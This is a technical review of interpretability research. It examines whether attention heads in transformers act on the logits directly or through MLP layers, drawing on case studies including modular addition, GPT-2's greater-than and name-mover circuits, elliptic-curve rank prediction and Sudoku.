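
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

From these, the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Every term peaks at the correct answer. Several frequencies are necessary because one alone barely separates some wrong candidates from the correct answer. At frequency 14, the cosine for an answer off by 8 is 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it is −0.990.

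The formulas need products of a term from a and a term from b. Heads and neurons both supply some of them. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b, and the share A that goes to a is close to

A = ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The head's output is A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b), where v(t) is what it copies from token t. Because A also depends on a and b, the output contains products. To take a simple case, let β = 0 and v(t) = sin(wt). The output is then

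½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

and multiplying out the brackets gives, among other terms, −α sin(w(a + b)). Heads 0 and 2 compute products in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52.

Heads 1 and 3 copy nearly the same vectors, but when one gives 70% of its attention to a, the other gives about 30%. Their outputs therefore add up to roughly v(a) + v(b), which contains all five frequencies but no products. Nanda and colleagues speculate that training kept the embeddings small by penalising large weights, and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the embeddings.

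At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, then, the neurons receive mostly separate terms for a and b and must multiply them. Any curved function of a sum can do this to some extent; for example, (x + y)² contains 2xy. Although a ReLU is not a square, 433 of the 512 neurons behave much like a square, in that a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in each. Replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%.

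Terms that depend on only one input, a or b, could not have produced the answer by the direct route. Suppose the heads add F_c(a) + G_c(b) to the logit of each candidate c. For a fixed a, the correct answer takes every value from 0 to 112 exactly once as b varies, and so does the correct answer plus one. Summed over all pairs, F therefore adds the same amount to the logits of both, and by the same argument so does G. The heads' average contribution to the correct answer's logit is then exactly equal to their average contribution to its neighbour's. Only products of a term in a and a term in b can help directly, and the heads compute those mainly at two of the five frequencies.

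Nanda and colleagues also tested the direct route, a connection that carries the heads' outputs and the fixed embedding of the equals sign around the MLP to the unembedding. Replacing what this connection carries removes the direct effect of all four heads at once without changing the MLP's input.

| What the researchers changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Connection around the MLP, set to its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
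| Connection around the MLP, set to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Connection around the attention layer, set to zero | 19.1 |
| All heads, set to zero | 24.3 |

Cutting the connection around the MLP nearly quadrupled the loss but had no effect on accuracy, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that they can ignore the connection. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

A large direct effect can barely change a loss this close to zero, so converting the loss to logits is useful. If all 112 wrong answers had equal logits, a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ would mean that the correct answer leads by about 20.0, and a loss of 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ that it leads by about 18.6. The direct route would then contribute about 1.3 logits out of 20, or 1.1 if measured against the average. This estimate is rough because the average loss depends most on the pairs with the smallest lead, but it still supports the claim that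 the heads act mainly through the MLP, with a small direct contribution.

The loss of 24.3 is weak evidence about the route, because without the heads no information about a or b reaches the equals sign, so the model would fail whichever route the heads normally use. The loss of 19.1 is more surprising, because the connection around the attention layer carries only the fixed embedding of the equals sign. That embedding probably matters because it sets the neurons' baseline input, and so determines which of them a head can switch on.

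### Later work on modular arithmetic

Later work revised the explanation of the algorithm more than that of the pathway from the heads to the output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied the same type of transformer on other operations, such as combining permutations. It generalised adding angles to multiplying matrices, with one matrix representing each element being combined.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the original algorithm became known as the "Clock", and other researchers later found that different training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. One-layer networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while transformers learned far fewer.

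Multiplication modulo 113 at first seemed messier because the trained models appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of Fourier transform. Earlier analyses used a transform suited to addition, while one suited to multiplication shows only a few frequencies. The model turns multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The exponents add like numbers on a clock, and the neurons again fall into groups by frequency.

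These results describe what a network computes, but another network could divide the same computation differently between heads and neurons. The small direct effect in the 2023 model therefore may not appear in a network trained with different settings, though a single ablation can check this.

### The sign of a subtraction

Heads could in principle compute the sign of a − b without any MLP neurons. If they added b − a to the logit of "−" and subtracted it from the logit of "+", the model would output "−" whenever b was larger, so only a measurement can rule out this direct route.

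One researcher examined this task in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and four heads. It reads two numbers below 100 and predicts first the sign and then the size of their difference. The researcher writes its logits as

logits = W_U W_out ReLU(W_in Σ_h a_h)

where a_h is the output of head h, W_in holds the vectors that the neurons read, and W_out those that they write. This leaves out everything the heads and the embedding send directly to the logits. The researcher reports having checked that these direct contributions are negligible compared with the MLP's, but gives no figure.

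Experiments on the neurons also offer some support. The researcher fitted a line, c₁(a − b) + c₂, to each neuron's input and classed the 270 neurons with |c₁| > 0.001 as important for the sign.

| What the researcher changed | Loss on the sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 neurons to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.5% |
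| Replaced every neuron's input with its straight line | 0.080 | 97.9% |

The heads still wrote to the logits while the 270 neurons were off, so their direct output was not enough to produce the right sign. But 12.7% accuracy is far below the roughly 50% that a model gets by always choosing the same sign, so zeroing must have done more than remove information about which number is larger. It probably also removed a constant that the logits depend on. Setting each neuron to its average activation instead would show more clearly how well the heads' direct output predicts the sign on its own.

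To find what each head adds to the neurons' inputs, the researcher multiplied the embedding by the head's value and output matrices and then by the neurons' input weights. This gives a table with a row for every token and a column for every neuron. Each entry is what the token would add to the neuron's input if the head attended only to that token, so multiplying the entry by the actual attention weight gives what the head adds from that token.

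For neurons that matter for the sign, these contributions change roughly in a straight line with the size of the number. In one example, neuron 17, a straight line explains between 53% and 97% of the variation, depending on the head. Heads 0 and 1 attend mainly to b, heads 2 and 3 mainly to a, and the two pairs have slopes of opposite sign. The neuron adds them up and receives approximately

0.126 − 0.024(a − b)

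For 20 − 50 this is 0.846, so the neuron activates. For 50 − 20 it is −0.594, so the ReLU returns zero. The neuron turns off once a exceeds b by about 5.

The important neurons mostly raise the logit of "−" and lower that of "+". When the researcher zeroed the embeddings of both numbers, the logits were 18.6 for "+" and 6.2 for "−", so the model chose "+" by default. "+" is the correct answer for 50.5% of pairs, since a result of zero counts as positive. The heads supply the two terms of the subtraction, and the neurons turn the difference into a signal that grows only when the result is negative.

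### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a behaviour that GPT-2 small was not specifically trained for. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. The total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

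The counterfactuals were the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. Almost every end year is valid after 1701, so a component given this input stops suppressing the years up to 32.

They traced the circuit backwards from the logits. First they used path patching to change each head's and MLP layer's direct contribution to the logits at the last position, one component at a time. MLP layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from zero) and one head in layer 9 had the largest effects. Those MLP layers cannot read the start year from its earlier position, so the researchers next changed what each earlier component sends through them. For MLP 10, this meant changing both the route that goes straight to the logits and the one that continues through MLP 11.

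MLPs 10 and 11 rely mostly on earlier MLP layers. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and the head in layer 9, and MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8. Information about the year therefore passes from the heads to MLPs 8 and 9, and from there to the later MLPs and the logits.

The heads in the circuit attend from the last position to the start year. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding, the top token in the whole vocabulary was the start year. After "1732", these heads favour "32", which is a wrong answer. They supply the MLP layers with the number to exceed, but a reader who saw only their direct scores could conclude that they work against the task. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above 32, and the output of MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years.

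MLP 8 looks more like the heads, because its output does not favour the later years. The researchers explained this by patching its two routes separately, and did the same for the layers after it:

| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct route | Drop, through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | only route | none |

The deeper a head is in the model, the more it acts on the output directly rather than through MLP layers. A head that feeds MLP 8 may therefore act through several MLP layers in sequence, and measuring only the routes through a single MLP layer would miss much of its effect.

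To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave the 01 prompts to every path outside it. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they instead used the 01 prompts inside the circuit and the real ones outside, the score was −36.6%.

The circuit in this test includes the heads' direct connections to the logits, so the test does not show that the heads need the MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues kept these connections because many of the heads affect the logits directly, though less than the MLP layers do. Their comparison with other circuits of similar size is better evidence, because circuits that shared no MLP layer with the original performed very poorly. A stricter version of the test would also send 01 input along the heads' direct connections and measure how much of the 72.7% remains.

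It is also not fully clear what information the neurons take from the heads. Removing the two dimensions in which the heads' outputs arrange the years in order hardly affected performance, even though that ordering looks like a convenient input for a comparison. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. The neurons may use the year in a nonlinear form, or get some information about it from elsewhere.

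Within MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because each neuron writes a fixed pattern over the end years and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

GPT-2 small also uses this circuit when the heads supply a year but the task calls for a different comparison. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be 32 or lower, but the model predicts a later year.

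### Greater-than with learned features

Two later studies revisited the greater-than task using learned features in place of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues found that small sets of transcoder features did better than equally small sets of neurons. This supports the idea that a few units in an MLP layer account for much of the layer's contribution to the task, though it suggests that neurons are not the most compact way to describe those units.

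In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to build an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the graph's features start at the token "11" and lead to the last position, which agrees with the information flow Hanna and colleagues found. The most influential group of features promotes large numbers, and these features are often in later layers.

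Individual features looked less like a comparison than the original neurons did. One of the strongest promotes years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings from 10 to about 30, and a third responds only to 11. Hanna and colleagues had left open whether the MLP layers store memorised answers or do something more general. These features look more like entries in a lookup table, which suggests memorisation.

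The graph also contained features that earlier work had not reported. One feature promotes even endings after an odd start year. In ordinary text, it activates before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition in general. Another feature promotes multiples of five.

Goodfire selected all these features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Using more prompts might exclude some of the odd features. The scores also measure each feature's effect on the logits in isolation, and for several features they do not match the texts that activate the feature most.

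Neither study tested the heads' direct route again, so both leave open how much the heads add to the logits by themselves.

### Predicting the rank of an elliptic curve

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* shows that an analyst can learn a lot about a model's neurons without measuring whether its heads act directly or through the MLP layers. Each of the paper's 50 models has two layers, with four heads and 512 neurons per layer. The input is a list of 128 numbers, in which the entry for each prime p depends on how many points an elliptic curve has modulo p. The model predicts from this list whether the curve has rank 0 or rank 1, with about 99% accuracy.

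Number theorists have a rough method for the same decision, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

S = (1 / log B) × Σ a_p (log p) / p

where a_p is the entry for prime p before scaling, and the sum runs over primes below B, leaving out a few exceptional ones. For large B, S tends to be near ½ for rank 0 and near −½ for rank 1. In the model that the paper examines most closely, several second-layer neurons have learned almost this formula. The input of one of them, neuron 99, gives the primes weights whose order matches the formula's with a correlation of 0.997. Its input is usually positive for rank 0 and negative for rank 1, so the ReLU itself makes the decision.

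A classifier given only 20 such neurons separates the ranks with an AUROC of 0.992. Together, the neurons add an average of 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves, but only 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model classifies curves as rank 1 mainly because this push towards rank 0 is missing.

The argument that heads work through this MLP relies on direct logit attribution (DLA). The MLP's average DLA score was 7.5 times that of a single head and 3.2 times that of the first-layer MLP. Together, the heads accounted for less than 15% of the logit variance.

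The ratio of 7.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model has eight heads, so if they all pushed in the same direction, their combined score would be about 1.07 times the MLP's. The ratio also compares average sizes, so an MLP that added 5 to the logit difference on every curve would score high without helping to tell the curves apart. The 15% figure avoids both problems because it covers all the heads and counts only what varies between curves.

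But even the 15% figure measures only the heads' direct contribution to the output, not what they contribute through the MLP. As a group, the heads must supply the MLP's information about the curve, because only attention can bring that information to the summary token, where the model makes its prediction.

That argument applies to the heads as a group, but it does not show which heads feed the 20 neurons or how a head's effect through the MLP compares with its direct effect. The direct route is a serious alternative here, as it was for subtraction, because a Mestre–Nagao sum is a weighted sum over positions, which heads could write straight to the logits. That sum alone separates the ranks with an AUROC of about 0.95.

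Attention weights do not settle the question either. In the representative model, patching had the largest effect at the prime 31, but the head that the paper compares with the patching results gave 31 almost no attention. That head attended most to 11, which was not among the ten positions with the largest effects.

Path patching could show whether the heads act directly or through the MLP layers, using pairs of curves with different ranks, like the 200 in the paper's patching experiment. With the LayerNorm scales fixed, an experimenter would run the model on a rank-0 curve and replace what all eight heads write at the summary token with their outputs on a rank-1 curve. In one run the new outputs would go only to the final residual stream, and in another only to the MLP layers. If the heads act mainly through the MLPs, the first run should barely change the logit difference and the second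 should nearly reverse the prediction. Repeating the second run with the 20 neurons frozen would show how much of the effect passes through them. Testing one head at a time, with later heads frozen, would show which heads supply the sum.

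## Small models in which heads write the answer directly

Copying tasks are a natural place to look for heads that write the answer directly, because attention heads can copy a word without the help of MLP layers. Completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" only requires picking out "Mary" and moving it to the end of the sentence, whereas adding two numbers requires combining them, which MLP neurons can help with. Several studies have found heads that write the answer directly, but few measured how much of a head's effect is direct.

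### Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups for the Mary-and-John task. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, which lets the S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads towards "Mary". The three main name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

The researchers identified these three heads with a form of path patching that counts effects through later MLP layers as direct. Two further tests excluded those layers. In one, they took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81).

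The other test checked whether the heads copy names in general. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. They then applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

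So the unembedding converts these heads' outputs directly into a higher logit for the name they attend to. Neither test measures how much the later MLP layers strengthen or weaken that effect.

The heads' total effect is not useful here because of self-repair. Knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the correct name's logit but do so less when the name-mover heads stop promoting that name.

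### What the MLP knock-outs show

Wang and colleagues also knocked out MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Knocking out the first layer alone reversed the model's preference. Knocking out any other single layer had little effect, but knocking out the other eleven together took the average logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured "John".

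This test doesn't show that the name-mover heads need MLP layers to turn their output into an answer, because most of the layers it covers come before those heads. Only MLP layers 9, 10 and 11 come after heads 9.6 and 9.9, and only layers 10 and 11 come after head 10.0. Knocking out layers 1 to 8 changes the input to the name-mover heads, not what happens to their output.

Bad input alone can reverse the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that these heads sent the wrong signals about the repeated name. The results roughly followed

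logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the heads signal the correct position for the repeated name and −1 if they signal the other name's position. T is 1 if they signal the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Reversing only the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, with every MLP layer still running.

If both signals vanished, the formula would give 0, though the researchers did not test a missing position signal. Losing them would therefore not fully explain −1.1. Without the MLP layers, something else probably also tilts the model towards "John", perhaps heads that copy any name they attend to, since "John" appears twice.

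The results of knocking out single MLP layers are equally hard to interpret. One MLP layer may make up for the loss of another, so small individual effects don't rule out a large effect through the MLP layers. The first MLP layer's importance is also little evidence about the name-mover heads, which come long after it. Only two heads in the circuit, 0.1 and 0.10, come early enough to act through that layer, and they detect repeated tokens.

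Measuring the name-mover heads' MLP route would take a comparison with MLP layers 9 to 11 frozen. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers found 16 heads that set the language of the answer. They patched in these heads' outputs from a question in another language, held other parts of the model fixed, and counted how often the answer changed language:

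| Held fixed during the patch | Coloured-shape task | Object task |
|---|---|---|
| Other attention heads in layers 33–35 | 91.3% | 79.7% |
| MLP layers 28–32 | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| MLP layers 33–35 | 0.9% | 5.0% |

These heads act through MLP layers. Freezing either group of MLP layers nearly removed the effect, which suggests that the signal passes through both groups in turn. This result does not establish how the name-mover heads act, because they do a different job in a different model, but the same three measurements would show which pathway they use.

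Variengien, one of the researchers who found the Mary-and-John circuit, later ran a stricter test of it. He kept every path from the embeddings to the circuit's early inputs, but only the direct links between heads inside the circuit. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, and varied widely. Many of the paths he removed must matter, but the test does not show how many run through MLP layers and how many through other heads.

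### Tracing the same circuit from a single run

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, returned to this task with UNPACK, a method that needs one run of the model and no patching. It starts with each component's direct logit attribution (DLA) score and passes that credit backwards until all of it reaches the token embeddings. A head's credit goes first to the tokens it attends to, then to the earlier components that supplied its queries, keys and values. An MLP layer's credit goes first to its neurons, then to the components that supplied their inputs.

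On 100 Mary-and-John prompts, the best version of the method gave the correct name more credit than any other token 97% of the time. It also recovered the known links between heads. For example, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first among the heads that supply the name-mover heads' queries. On one prompt, the strongest path into an S-inhibition head's values ran from the second mention of the repeated name through the first MLP layer. This fits the idea that the first MLP layer matters because it prepares tokens for later heads to read.

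UNPACK could in principle compare the credit a name-mover head receives directly with the credit that reaches it through MLP layers 9 to 11, but the published rankings cover links between heads and do not make this comparison. Chen, van Stein and Plaat warn that MLP layers collect large scores simply because so many paths pass through them, so the comparison would need caution. The credit also describes a single run, not the effect of removing a head.

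They did intervene on the model to check the scores that UNPACK uses to pass credit backwards. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they subtracted one component's output from the input of every later MLP layer, or from the input of every later attention layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The component's output stayed in the residual stream, so its direct route to the logits remained open. Components in early layers had the largest effects through MLP layers, while heads in late layers had the largest effects through attention. The test does not compare either indirect route with the direct one. It does separate the two indirect routes, although a change sent to an MLP layer could still continue through later heads.

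### Two heads and no MLP layer

Another way to settle the MLP question is to train a model without MLP layers. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the Mary-and-John task to symbols. Each prompt gives two names and then repeats one of them, and the model must predict the other. With six possible names, there are only 60 prompts. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no LayerNorm.

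A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, but with two heads it answered every prompt correctly. The first head attends about equally to the two names at the start, and its output aligns best with the sum of their directions. The second head attends to the repeated name and to the first mention of the other name. Its output aligns best with the correct name's direction minus the repeated name's.

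Suppose, with invented numbers, that each head adds or subtracts exactly one logit for each name:

| | Correct name | Repeated name | Each name not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The heads contribute equally to the correct name's logit. But the first head adds nothing to the logit difference between the two names in the prompt, because it raises both equally. It raises the correct name only relative to the four names that are not in the prompt. Scoring the heads by the usual logit difference would therefore attribute the whole effect to the second head. In the trained model, the two heads' roles are less separate, because the second head also writes partly in the direction of the sum.

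The average attention patterns can't fully explain how the model finds the answer. For example, the prompts "John Mary Mary" and "Mary John John" have different correct answers. If the first head attended equally to the two opening names, and the second head attended equally to the repeated name and the other one, each head would copy an even mixture of "John" and "Mary", and both prompts would produce the same final residual stream. The model must therefore rely on unequal attention weights, or on weights that change with the names. The averages don't show these differences, but the projections of the heads' outputs include their effect.

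In a one-layer model without an MLP, attention heads can only affect the output directly, and without LayerNorm their direct logit attribution (DLA) scores are exact. But the result does not show that GPT-2 small solves the task this way, since GPT-2 small has MLP layers and was trained on ordinary text.

Even in a model without MLP layers, a head can act indirectly, through a later head. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the second head's values reduced accuracy by about 93%. The first head could still write to the logits in both tests, so its direct output was not enough to solve the task.

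### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Each of its 729 placement tokens represents placing one digit in one cell. The model solves 97.5% of new puzzles. Much of the task is working out which digits a cell can't contain, because no digit may appear twice in a row, column or 3×3 box.

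Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. DLA shows that these heads lower the logits of digits already present there and raise the logits of digits still missing. A head can change many logits with one vector because related tokens have similar unembedding vectors. Tokens that share a row and a digit have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with close to zero for unrelated tokens.

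To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced three heads' outputs with their averages over 1,280 puzzles. They measured the change in the logits of illegal placements in each head's own region and in a similar region as a control:

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
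| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

When each head's output was replaced with its average, illegal moves in that head's region became more plausible, as expected from the DLA scores. This test does not isolate the direct route, because every later layer also receives the average. The layer-4 head has 512 routes to the output, the layer-5 head has 128 and the layer-6 head has 32, and only one of each head's routes is direct. Because the test results agree in sign with the DLA scores, a direct contribution is likely, but the test does not measure its size. Subtracting each head's average DLA score from its score on the same illegal placements would give an estimate of the direct effect to compare with the table.

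An indirect effect is also likely, because neurons in the last MLP layer depend on the same kind of information. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons there that each activate when only one digit can go in a particular cell. On boards with two cells that each allowed only one digit, they took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and set their activations to their averages. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose by 0.66.

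No head or MLP layer comes after these neurons, so the drop of 11.4 is their direct effect, including any change in the final LayerNorm. Projecting their output weights onto the placement tokens gave a boost of only 3.00. That may be the boost per unit of activation, in which case an activation near 4 would explain the drop of 11.4.

As in the elliptic-curve models, these neurons must get their information from the heads as a group. The researchers tested heads and neurons separately, so the results don't show which heads supply it or how strongly.

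The measured effect of the last MLP layer depends heavily on which wrong token is used for comparison. A neuron for a cell raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by almost the same amount, so it hardly affects the logit difference between the correct digit and another digit in the same cell. The correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP layer runs. However, the neuron strongly affects the logit difference between a placement in its cell and one elsewhere on the board. The same head could therefore seem to bypass the last MLP layer when the wrong token is another digit in the cell, but depend on it when the wrong token is a placement elsewhere.

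### A head that suppresses copying

Of these cases, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has the best published separation of direct and indirect effects. This head opposes the correct name in the Mary-and-John task, and McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary text it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

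To separate the head's direct and indirect effects, the researchers replaced its contribution with an average along the direct path alone, and then along the indirect paths alone. They measured how much each change increased the model's loss on web text. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path.

Three components come after head 10.7: MLP layer 10, the heads of layer 11, and MLP layer 11. If the layer-11 heads are treated as a group, the head's output can take seven indirect paths, three of which pass only through MLP layers. The researchers separately tested the connection from head 10.7 to head 11.10, which also suppresses copying. Replacing head 10.7's contribution to every indirect path except this connection raised the loss only about half as much as replacing its contribution to all the indirect paths.

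The two heads interact because head 11.10 responds to whatever the model is about to copy. If head 10.7 has already suppressed "love", head 11.10 has less left to suppress. But if head 11.10 doesn't receive the signal from head 10.7, it suppresses "love" a second time and the prediction gets worse.

If these effects roughly add up, MLP layers alone account for at most about half of the head's indirect effect on the loss. This limit is rough because the remaining indirect routes could partly cancel each other. The indirect effect is smaller than the direct one, so the head seems to act mainly by writing to the logits. The result also depends on the score used. Leaving the connection to head 11.10 intact made little difference to the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's full set of predicted probabilities changes.

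The head's weights support the account of its direct effect. For 84.7% of tokens, if the head attends to the token, its output makes that token one of the ten most suppressed in the vocabulary. Like the name-copying test, this calculation starts from the output of the first MLP layer and skips all later MLP layers. On web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

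The paper's best-known result is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. To calculate it, the researchers kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, and only for tokens that the model was already likely to predict. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the disturbance to that from averaging out the head's entire direct effect:

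share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Here D_kept and D_removed are the average KL divergences from the original model's predictions. The 76.9% is therefore a share of the head's direct effect and excludes any effect through MLP layers.

### Small language models with and without MLP layers

Comparing language models that differ only in whether they have MLP layers would be useful. The TransformerLens library includes twelve small models with one to four layers. At each depth, one model has only attention, and two have MLP layers with different activation functions.

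The attention-only models have no MLP layers, so again their heads cannot act through one. The same is true of the model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which has 3 million parameters and two attention layers of eight heads each. Its two induction heads are in the second and last layer, so they can affect the logits only directly.

The models with MLP layers raise harder questions. Their developer asked how a one-layer model with an MLP differs from an attention-only one, and whether the MLP fixes a type of error that Elhage and colleagues described. Suppose a head attends from the current token q back to an earlier token k. Leaving out LayerNorm, its direct contribution to the logit of a next token o is

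A(q, k) × V(k, o)

where A is the attention weight and V depends only on the earlier token and the possible next token. To complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head can attend to "keep" and raise both "mind" and "bay". But q affects only the attention weight, so the head raises the two words in the same proportion after "in" as after "at". It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

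Several heads with different attention patterns could together reduce this error, as could the current token's direct contribution. An MLP neuron that activates only when a head supplies "keep" and the current token is "in" could also help, because it can raise "mind" without raising "bay". The head would then contribute to the correct choice through the MLP, even though its direct output cannot distinguish the two phrases.

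A one-layer model is simple enough to measure completely how much of a head's effect is direct and how much goes through the MLP, by path patching the head on "keep … in" and tracking the logit difference between "mind" and "bay". Nobody seems to have published this measurement for these models. Comparing the losses of the attention-only and MLP models would not replace it, because a model trained with an MLP may learn different heads.
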